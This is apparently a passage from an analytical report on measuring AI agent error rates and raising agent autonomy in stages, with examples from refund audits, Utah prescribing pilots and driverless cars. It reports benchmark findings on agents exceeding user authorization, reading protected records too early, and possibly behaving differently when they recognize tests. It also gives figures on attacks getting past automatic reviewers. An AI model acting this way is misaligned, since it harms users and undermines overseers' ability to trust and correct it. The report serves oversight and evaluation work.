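Suppose the retailer stops checking every refund and instead audits a random 5%, or 100 of the 2,000 each month. If each refund has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, half the rate used so far, the agent would make about ten errors a month. The chance that all 100 audited refunds are correct is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so in most months the auditor would see none of the errors.

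Even that assumes the auditor recognizes every error. If they recognize 80% of errors, the chance of finding one falls to about 33%. The audit also recovers very little money, since it examines only one wrong refund in 20 on average.

Random audits are better at finding faults that last or affect many cases. After six months, the auditor will have checked 600 refunds, with about a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If a software update made 20% of refunds wrong, an auditor who checked 5% of each week's refunds (about 23) would have a 99% chance of seeing an error in the first week. An audit at the end of the month would also find the fault, but by then the retailer could no longer cancel most of the payments.

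The retailer can find more errors with the same amount of work by checking riskier cases. Suppose half of the ten wrong refunds occur among 200 requests with unclear photos. Auditing 100 of those requests gives about a 92% chance of including an error, versus 39% for the random audit. But a targeted audit would exaggerate the agent's overall error rate and miss problems in the other 1,800 requests. Splitting the 100 checks evenly between unclear photos and refunds chosen at random gives about a 78% chance of including an error. The 50 random refunds also provide an unbiased, though small, monthly sample of the agent's work.

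## Measuring error rates and how much testing is enough

In the illustrative refund example, a random audit of 50 refunds a month would quickly expose an agent that gets one in ten wrong. It would hardly distinguish an agent that errs once in 100 refunds from one that errs once in 1,000, because in most months the auditor would find no errors by either. Developers who drop approval steps because "the agent rarely errs" are usually claiming an error rate this low. To support that claim, they have to decide what counts as an error and run enough trials.

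### What counts as an error

An agent can go wrong in several ways, and each needs its own count:

- **Failed tasks:** the agent doesn't do what the user asked. For example, it leaves a valid refund request unanswered.
- **Harmful actions:** the agent causes damage, such as by refunding a parcel that arrived intact.
- **Actions beyond its authority:** the agent does something nobody allowed, such as reading another customer's orders to see how staff settled a similar complaint. This counts even if nobody loses anything.

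Many published agent scores measure completed tasks, but p in the expected-loss formula is the chance of a harmful action. An agent that completes 95% of its tasks may stop harmlessly on the other 5%, or it may delete something each time. It may also overstep its authority on the tasks it completes.

An error rate also means little unless the developer states its denominator. If the refund agent makes six tool calls per request and wrongly pays one request in 100, its error rate is 1% per request but only 0.17% per call.

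### How small rates add up over a long task

If each action independently has a chance p of being harmful, the chance that a task of k actions includes at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Harmful actions | Task of 10 actions | Task of 100 actions | Task of 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

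If 99.9% of an agent's actions are safe, as a developer might advertise, the agent will still do something unsafe in about one in ten tasks of 100 actions. For 99% of such tasks to finish without an unsafe action, only about one action in 10,000 can be unsafe.

Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands a request may make ten bad calls in a row and then none for a week. This clustering doesn't change the expected number of harmful actions, but it concentrates them in fewer tasks. Agents also notice and repair some of their own mistakes, such as breaking a file, but they can't undo others, such as sending an email.

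### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has handled n requests without a failure. If each request fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally look for the failure rate at which a record this good would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

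p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one in 20 series of n trials would have no failures.

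For the illustrative refund agent, the rule gives the following figures.

| Refunds checked, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong refunds a month the bound still allows | Amount wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 | $1,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 | $120 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 | $12 |

Three hundred refunds without an error can't rule out the 1% error rate assumed in this example. Checking 3,000 refunds at two minutes each would cost the retailer $3,000, or a month and a half of the wages it hopes to save by dropping the clerk.

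#### What weakens a clean result

The bound rises with each failure, to about 4.7/n with one and about 6.3/n with two. A developer who finds one error in 300 refunds can therefore claim only that the error rate is below about 1.6%.

An error-free test result is misleading if the developer repeated the test until they got one. An agent that errs on 1% of refunds has about a 5% chance of handling 300 without an error, but if the developer runs the test five times, the chance of at least one error-free result is about 23%. A developer who has fixed a fault can fairly start a new count, but should report the earlier attempts too.

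The rule also assumes that the person checking the refunds catches every error. If they catch only 80% of errors, the bound after 300 refunds with no errors found is 3 ÷ (0.8 × 300), or 1.25%.

The rule can also be too pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. Suppose the retailer tests 300 complete requests, each with five different actions, and finds no errors. Adding a 1% bound for each action gives 5% per request. Counting whole requests gives 1% from the same data, so it is better to test the whole task when possible.

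#### How much testing is enough

The answer depends on the loss the developer can accept. If L is the acceptable loss per month, rearranging the expected-loss formula gives the highest tolerable error rate, and the rule of three then gives the number of clean trials needed to support it:

n ≈ 3 × N × (1 − c) × s ÷ L

Suppose the retailer will accept $100 a month in losses from refunds. If it issues 2,000 refunds of $60 each month and recovers half the wrong payments, it needs about 1,800 error-free trials. For the emails, where each leak costs $10,000 and nobody can recall it, keeping losses to the same $100 requires 600,000 error-free trials, or 25 years of the retailer's correspondence. For rare and very costly errors, testing can't replace a limit on what the agent can disclose.

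### Intervals for the published reviewer tests

Companies that sell automatic reviewers usually publish a single percentage for each test. Anthropic has published counts for Claude Code's auto mode, so readers can calculate 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

| Measurement | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's misses on real overeager actions | 17% of 52 | 9% to 30% |
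| Auto mode's misses on synthetic data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | 4% to 7% |
| Auto mode's false alarms on real actions | 0.4% of 10,000 | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Dangerous commands caught by paid testers | 13.6% of 1,053 | 12% to 16% |
| The same commands caught by auto mode | 89% of 1,053 | 87% to 91% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary work but the least precise. The reviewer might miss anywhere from one overeager action in 11 to almost one in three. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way would take roughly 220 examples. Real examples are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a live session and somebody has to notice.

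A larger sample cannot fix the problem with that last condition. Anthropic's examples came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward. If people and the reviewer overlook the same subtle actions, the sample excludes those actions and the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

In the experiment with paid testers, the intervals are far apart, so chance doesn't explain auto mode's advantage. Any doubts about that comparison have to be about its design.

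#### Why 720 attempts aren't 720 trials

In the Trajectory Labs test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude in auto mode. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at 3/720, or 0.4%, but the attacks came from only 72 scenarios. If a model resists a scenario once, it will probably resist it again, so the repeats add less information than new scenarios would.

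Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size. With ten runs per scenario, it is 720 ÷ (1 + 9r), where r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If r is 0, all 720 runs count and the bound is 0.4%. If r is 1, the repeats add no information, so the effective sample size is 72 and the bound is about 4%. If r is 0.5, the effective sample size is about 131 and the bound is 2.3%.

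The same point applies to OpenAI's Codex with automatic review, where 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. Those 42 successes could come from five scenarios that nearly always work, or from 42 scenarios that each worked once. An attacker who found one of the five could reuse it with confidence, so a developer should ask for results by scenario.

### The evidence from driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

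That is the best case, because it assumes a perfect record. To measure a death rate near the human one to within 20%, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which means driving 8.8 billion miles and would take the same fleet about 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to test for those. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't establish safety before cars went on sale, and that measuring their safety would take longer as the cars improved.

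Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has almost covered that distance, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its figures imply about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for average drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Chance can't plausibly explain this 95% reduction. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found a smaller but still large difference over roughly 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

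Even so, Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. Its record also combines many versions of its software, because dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each. The current version therefore has much less evidence of its own than the headline figure suggests.

Waymo collected these miles after it had removed the driver, so they couldn't have justified that decision. It approves each new version through a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe, and later uses the crash record to check whether that process works. Agent developers face the same difficulty because the best evidence about how an agent performs unsupervised comes from letting it work unsupervised. This is a reason to limit the damage the agent can do while they collect that evidence.

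Agent developers also lack much of the data that makes Waymo's comparison possible. American regulators require operators of driverless cars to report every crash with an alleged injury, and Waymo takes its human benchmark from police records, adjusted for the streets it uses. Nobody keeps such records for refunds, but the retailer could create its own benchmark by having a second person check a sample of its clerks' past decisions. If the clerks got 2% wrong, an agent whose error rate had an upper bound of 1% would be an improvement.

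### How often agents exceed their authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced AuthorizationBench, which tests whether agents stay within what a user has authorized. They collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and expanded them into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and particular actions it doesn't authorize.

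In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, but it exceeds its authority by first posting some of the user's sensitive code on the forum under the user's name.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. They ran each of the 24 combinations on 286 tasks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Their sandbox left unauthorized actions technically possible, and a simulated user answered any questions the agent asked.

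The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate for each combination ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. Several of the comparisons bear on common justifications for autonomy:

- **More reasoning:** this made almost no difference overall, with 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort going beyond the user's authority.
- **Harmful consequences:** agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorized action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a gap that could be due to chance.
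- **Attackers:** ordinary pressures led to overstepping in 23.5% of runs, compared with 17.6% for malicious instructions, so a developer who tests only against attacks would miss much of the problem.
- **Asking first:** agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others.

The benefit of asking remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This is still a correlation, and agents may ask more often on tasks where the boundary is easier to see. The simulated user also refused every unauthorized proposal, so a real person who approves requests out of habit would provide less protection.

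Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep on one. That holds only for tasks like theirs, which they built from cases where agents had already overstepped, so the rate for ordinary work may be much lower. But they counted only the unauthorized actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. Each run also had a five-minute limit, and longer tasks would give agents more opportunities to overstep.

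The number of runs also makes the result look more precise than it is. The margin of error is about one percentage point either way if all 6,864 runs are treated as independent, almost five points if the 286 tasks are treated as the sample, and about 12 if the 44 original cases are.

#### Looking before checking

*DeputyBench* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests whether a company's agent has the narrower skill of finding out that a request is forbidden without breaking a rule while it investigates. Each task has two versions, with the same request but different company records. In one version, for example, a new payee has passed verification and the agent should pay the invoice. In the other, verification has failed, and the agent should refuse without opening the payee's confidential bank details.

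An agent succeeds only if it handles both versions of a task correctly, so it can't score well by refusing or approving everything. On 100 difficult tasks, the best of 11 model configurations succeeded 59.8% of the time. Two configurations of Gemini 4 opened protected records too early in about a third of the forbidden cases. Two configurations of GPT-6.2 rarely did so, but they refused between 32% and 45% of legitimate requests.

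Across all the models, 78.3% of violations were premature reads and only 9.3% were wrong decisions made with enough evidence. A developer who looked only at final decisions would have missed most of the violations. The result also counts against the common practice of letting agents read anything without approval. The refund agent should confirm who a customer is before opening their order history, and the retailer's software can enforce this sequence.

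A fairly easy remedy is to tell agents which checks to make. Zhao and Lin did this on 12 tasks from a separate set, without saying what the checks would show. Success rose from between 31% and 86%, depending on the model, to at least 97% for all four models they tried. The agents could apply the rules but hadn't anticipated them. As with AuthorizationBench, the low scores on the 100 tasks don't estimate error rates in ordinary use, because Zhao and Lin used models' results to select those tasks and make them harder.

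### The argument from capability

Some arguments for autonomy start from what models can do rather than how often they err. Anthropic sees signs of a "deployment overhang", meaning that users give models less latitude than the models can handle. Part of its evidence is an estimate from METR, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By comparison, the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

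Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Five hours is how long a person would need, not how long the model runs, so there would be no gap if a model finished such a task in 42 minutes. METR also tests models without human interaction or real consequences, whereas Claude Code sessions involve both.

#### Why 50% success isn't enough

A model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% time horizon, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, an older model, which could handle tasks of two hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. Extending a standard curve through those two points gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. This calculation is rough, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason not to take it literally: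 tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes.

A 50% success rate can still justify delegation when someone checks the result. Suppose a task would take a programmer five hours, the agent succeeds half the time, and checking its work takes 30 minutes. Delegating saves the programmer two and a half hours per task on average, or two hours after subtracting the time spent checking. This gain depends on the check being quick and on failed attempts doing no damage, and neither is guaranteed when an agent works unsupervised.

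#### Newer estimates

METR's time horizon estimate has risen since Anthropic's study. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had nearly exhausted METR's supply of difficult tasks. In November, METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and that METR's original plot had shown the horizon doubling every four months. At that pace, a horizon of 12 hours in March would have reached about 48 hours by November.

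The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

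The results on judgment may matter more for autonomy. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has an automatic test of success, and neither does deciding whether a user would have wanted a particular deletion. Models that improve at coding may therefore not improve as much at judging when to stop.

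AuthorizationBench tests the capability argument more directly. Across its 24 combinations, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between how many tasks an agent completed and how often it exceeded its authority. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks and had some of the highest rates of overstepping. However, three of the four models had nearly the same completion rate, so the comparison could have missed a modest relationship. The overhang claim is convincing about usefulness, because users probably could delegate longer tasks and get good results, but it doesn't give developers the p they need for the expected-loss formula.

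### Why test results may not carry over

A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in the test sample. It assumes that the agent's future tasks will resemble the test tasks, which may be untrue for several reasons.

#### Different tasks

Auto mode's 17% miss rate rose to 81% when Ji and colleagues tested it on ambiguous requests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the counts behind that figure, 115 misses among 142 dangerous actions. Taken at face value, these counts imply an interval of about 74% to 87%, well above the 9% to 30% from Anthropic's own examples. The difference comes mainly from the tasks, not chance. Similarly, a retailer that tests its agent only on domestic orders learns little about how it handles customs charges.

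#### Attackers

In Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, attackers succeeded far more often with 100 adaptive attempts than with one. Developers should therefore report the success rate for persistent attackers separately instead of averaging attacks into the ordinary error rate.

#### Failures that arrive together

Suppose a fault in the retailer's order database makes every refund wrong on one day in 90. The average error rate is 1.1%. If those errors were spread randomly, a test of 300 refunds would have only a 3.5% chance of finding none. But the retailer handles about 67 refunds a day, so a test of 300 consecutive refunds takes less than five days and has about a 95% chance of missing the bad day. A test that spread the same 300 checks evenly over the three months would almost certainly include it.

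#### Updates

Test results can become outdated even if only the software around the model changes. In AuthorizationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. A developer should therefore keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun it after every change to the model, the instructions or the tools. A few hundred cases will reveal a large drop in performance, but not a rise from one error in 1,000 to two.

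#### Models that recognize tests

A model may behave more carefully if it can tell it is being tested. Invented company names, empty inboxes and a password left in an obvious place are clues. A clean result may then show only how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested. A model that mistakes real work for a test may also be less careful than it should be.

Developers can make tests harder for the agent to recognize by building them from records of real work, with personal details replaced. They can also compare test results with random audits of the agent's live work. If the retailer estimates an error rate of 0.1% from its tests but an auditor finds three wrong refunds among 300 live ones, the tests are probably too easy or the agent behaves differently when tested. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% would make three or more errors in 300 refunds less than 1% of the time.

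## Raising an agent's autonomy in stages

Developers can raise an agent's autonomy in stages to collect evidence about its unsupervised work before they risk much on it. They first let the agent work alone on a few tasks where mistakes would do little harm, then use its record to decide on the next step. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) advises organizations to adopt an agent's capabilities only as fast as they can produce evidence about its output.

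### A procedure for promotion

A promotion lets an agent do something without approval that previously needed it. Six steps make the decision easier to defend:

1. **State what the promotion covers.** List the tasks, tools, environment and model version, because evidence about one combination may not apply to another.
2. **Run the agent under supervision.** Record what it proposed before the reviewer changed anything. Otherwise the record shows how well the agent and the reviewer did together.
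3. **Set the threshold beforehand.** Fix the number of cases, the definition of an error, the most errors allowed and what happens if the agent fails.
4. **Widen one permission at a time.** If a retailer raises the refund limit and stops checking emails in the same week, it won't know which change caused a rise in complaints.
5. **Name the events that withdraw the permission.** Decide who can withdraw it immediately, without calling a meeting.
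6. **Retest after any change** to the model, instructions, tools or environment.

Liu and colleagues also call for a new assessment after such changes. They assign a group of agents the highest risk tier of any member, so adding one high-risk agent can raise the whole group's tier.

An increase in autonomy should be easy to reverse. Zheng and colleagues explain how ExxonMobil could limit its data-repair agent to recommendations at first, let it act once the tools for undoing repairs had matured, and restrict it again if conditions changed. The company trusts this agent to act under supervision partly because staff can check its repairs against independent data. Staff can't check the conclusions of the company's oil-field adviser this way, and that agent is only allowed to give advice. Individual tasks within the adviser could still be given more autonomy as software becomes able to verify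 them.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is applying much of this procedure to medicine. The state can relax a rule for one company for a limited time, and in October 2026 it began letting Nolla Health use AI to issue first-time acne prescriptions to adults. The AI examines photographs of the patient's face and the patient's answers to a questionnaire, then chooses from pre-approved treatments applied to the skin. It doesn't treat severe acne.

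Oversight of Utah's AI prescribing pilot loosens in three stages. Two published accounts agree on the patient numbers but differ on the reviews. The first account below comes from ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which relays the company's own description, and the second comes from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

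| Stage | ABC News | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription | One physician approves every prescription |
| Up to 500 patients | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews its work daily |
| After that | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect | A physician reviews a sample each week |

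To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies may propose benchmarks, but the office and the relevant regulator must approve them, and missing a benchmark "stops the advance".

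The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also limits the relief to 12 months and to the services in Nolla's proposal. Any amendment needs signatures from all parties, so a good record with acne creams doesn't on its own allow the company to start prescribing antibiotics.

#### What a flawless record would show

If physicians found no errors in the first 100 patients' prescriptions, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 3%, by the rule of three. With no errors for 500 patients, the bound would fall to about 0.6%. If those 500 include the first 100, only 400 patients received prescriptions without prior approval, and the bound for those 400 would be about 0.75%.

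These records would reveal little about rare harm. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no case among 500 patients. Some side effects may also appear after the company has moved to the next stage. A physician who sees only the AI's photographs and questionnaire could also miss a problem that neither captured.

#### What the 95% threshold shows

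Nolla doesn't need a flawless record. With five disagreements in 100 cases, the upper bound on the true disagreement rate is about 10%. Many disagreements will be harmless differences of opinion, but the threshold counts them the same as dangerous mistakes unless a serious adverse event follows.

A test of 100 cases also can't reliably distinguish good systems from worse ones. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's earlier recommendations. An AI with a true agreement rate of 96% would have a 79% chance of reaching the threshold, while one with a rate of 92% would have an 18% chance. Requiring more cases could reduce the risk of failing a good system or passing a worse one, but it would take more of physicians' time.

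#### The slower refill pilot

Since January 2026, another company, Doctronic, has offered AI prescription renewals for about 190 drugs in Utah. At first, the AI could leave the approval stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 in each medication group. The revised rule is better because a good record with blood pressure drugs is weak evidence that the AI will handle antidepressants well.

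Raising autonomy in stages is also slower. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites figures showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January through September. If only completed refills count, at most two groups could have reached 250.

The choice of measure matters as much as the sample size. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. When that physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of them approved the renewal 97% of the time. Doctronic would meet a 95% threshold like Nolla's only on the second measure. A second opinion can correct an overcautious reviewer, but the second physician saw only cases the first wanted more information about, so the additional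 review could only raise the score.

Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, finds the pilot's safeguards meaningful. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the pilot a flawed regulatory playbook. Utah's medical licensing board, which learned of the pilot only after it had started, asked in April for its immediate suspension. The state kept it running and set up a working group with the board.

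### How auto mode became a default

Anthropic took about five months to turn auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, from an option into a default.

| Date in 2026 | Who used it | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| March | Users who switched it on | Anthropic's own tests, including the 17% miss rate on overeager actions |
| By August | All Anthropic staff, by default | Three harmful actions that it had stopped inside the company |
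| August 14 | New sessions on individual and team plans, by default | The experiment with paid testers, the flagged sessions and two outside evaluations |
| Late October | New sessions in most other Claude apps on those plans, by default | The same evidence, all of it from Claude Code |

Enterprise customers and those using Claude through its API or cloud partners at first had to opt in to auto mode. In August, Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month, after giving administrators time to review it. On October 22, it was still promising to email enterprise administrators before the change reached their organizations. By November, auto mode was the default for terminal and editor sessions on nearly all accounts. Some customers had already made the change themselves, including Garner Health, which made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

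The order has advantages. Volunteers used the reviewer first, Anthropic's own staff were exposed to its mistakes, and Apollo Research retested it on unseen attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. Users who had set a different default kept it. But individuals received the new default before companies with security teams, which are better able to notice a problem, though a mistake on one person's computer will usually do less damage than one inside a large company.

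Anthropic compared auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts, but it did not state in the August announcement what miss rate would have stopped the rollout or what event would reverse it. Anthropic may have set such limits internally, but without seeing them, outsiders can see that the results were favorable but cannot tell how bad they would have had to be to change the decision.

Anthropic didn't publish enough evidence to justify the October expansion. It says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but many users of its other apps aren't programmers. Their agents also use different tools, so a low miss rate on shell commands doesn't establish a low miss rate on calendar invitations. Auto mode may still be safer in those apps than the prompts it replaced, since office workers may approve prompts as readily as programmers do.

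### Autonomy certificates and assisted evaluation

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that a third party assess an agent's autonomy and issue a certificate. The certificate would state the highest level at which the agent operates, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government body such as AISI, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent stays at or below a stated level. The issuer would run its own private tests, then grant the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers could read the certificate before connecting their agents to it.

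A change to the agent or its environment could invalidate the certificate. For example, an agent that gains a tool for editing a database may need approval in new situations. The developer would then apply for renewal, and minor changes would get a faster review.

Frequent updates would make renewal difficult. Soldani checked the first edition of the handbook against version 2.1.241 of Claude Code on August 23, 2026, and the next edition against version 2.1.322 on November 12, 81 version numbers and 81 days later. An issuer would have to either decide which changes matter without testing them all, or certify a range of versions and accept that one of them might behave differently.

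#### Finding the level by adding help

The proposal includes a test called assisted evaluation, which measures how much help an agent needs. The tester chooses a success threshold and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches the threshold, it counts as Level 5, where the user only observes. Otherwise the tester repeats the tasks, allowing a person or another AI to approve or reject actions, as at Level 4. Each round adds more involvement until the agent reaches the threshold. The tester uses a log of the help given to determine which level fits the agent.

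Suppose the illustrative refund agent must settle 98% of test requests correctly. It manages 95% alone and 98.5% when a clerk rules on refunds above $200, which would make it a Level 4 agent. Testing every level can take five rounds, so a tester can save money by starting at the expected level and adding or removing help from there.

This test can show whether an approval requirement is enforced. If payment software blocks large refunds until a clerk responds, the agent will fail those tasks when no clerk is there to respond. If the requirement exists only in the agent's instructions, the agent may ignore it and issue the refund without approval, which would show that it can operate at a higher level of autonomy than its developer stated.

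But the threshold is based only on success, so the test doesn't show what happens when the agent fails. An agent that settles 98% of requests and leaves the rest unanswered would get the same autonomy level as one that settles 98% and sends money to the wrong people in the rest. A developer using assisted evaluation to support a promotion should count harmful actions separately.

Utah already has something like an issuer of autonomy certificates for its pilots. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires a company to provide a demonstration or sandbox that the office can try to break. If the product uses generative AI, the company must also report the attacks it has already tried. Outside experts review the proposal as well. The resulting decision is about whether the proposed use is safe enough to test, unlike a certificate of autonomy.

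### Safety cases and driverless permits

A safety case is like an autonomy case, but it covers a system's safety instead of its autonomy. It sets out the conditions it applies to, what must be true for the system to be acceptably safe, and the arguments and evidence for each point. The two cases can support each other. For example, evidence that an agent always consults its user before a risky step could form part of the argument that the agent is safe.

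For the illustrative refund agent, the main claim might be that unapproved refunds of up to $200 will lose the retailer less than $100 a month. That would depend on three supporting claims: the payment software blocks other accounts, the agent's error rate stays below a stated bound, and the bookkeeper finds mistakes within five days. Writing these down helps developers see what to recheck when something changes. If the bookkeeper goes on leave, for example, the third claim fails even though the agent hasn't changed.

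A safety case can also end up merely justifying a decision already made. After a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, an official review found that its safety case had missed the relevant dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. Before developers raise an agent's autonomy, someone outside the project should therefore try to argue against doing so.

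California's Department of Motor Vehicles grants autonomy to self-driving cars in stages, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment to the public. In 2025, it proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars. If a car completed that distance without a crash, the upper bound on its crash rate would still be 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human rate in the independent study of Waymo. Testing over that distance can expose a very bad system, but regulators need other evidence that a car is safe.

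The department has also moved a company back to a lower level of autonomy. In October 2023, it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers. About eleven weeks earlier, another state regulator had allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours.

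International rules have also gradually expanded what automated cars may do. UN Regulation 157 at first allowed cars to drive themselves in motorway lanes at up to 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. A broader UN regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to provide a safety case, an audited safety management system, and reports on vehicles already in use.

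### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. The law scales these measures to the system's risk, autonomy and setting. It generally requires two people to confirm the result when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face.

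The EU has postponed these requirements, which were due to apply in August 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products. An ordinary refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, choose the points at which a person must approve an action, and introduce agents gradually. It also recommends checking whether human oversight still works, since approvers may come to trust the agent too much. Security guidance from the United States, Australia and allied governments similarly recommends starting with low-risk tasks and expanding access in steps.

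None of these rules requires a person to approve everything an agent does, and Anthropic argues that none should. If people stop reading the prompts, a law requiring approval could put a person's approval on record for every dangerous action while preventing few of them.

There is still a reasonable case for requiring approval. An inspector can easily verify that a company requires it, whereas Anthropic's preferred standard, "being in a position to intervene", is harder to check. Approval also identifies someone who is responsible.

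Utah's rules meet part of this objection without making the approval stage permanent. Each AI-issued prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, companies must insure themselves against malpractice or cover the cost, and they can't disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of service. A patient still has someone to hold responsible after the approval stage ends, though this doesn't prevent the harm. State rules also can't waive federal ones, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needed federal review.

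A rule could require human approval for an agent's few most dangerous actions and, during a trial, for all of its actions. Reviewers are more likely to stay attentive for 100 patients than for 100,000, and their decisions provide evidence for the next stage.

### Why a staged record can mislead

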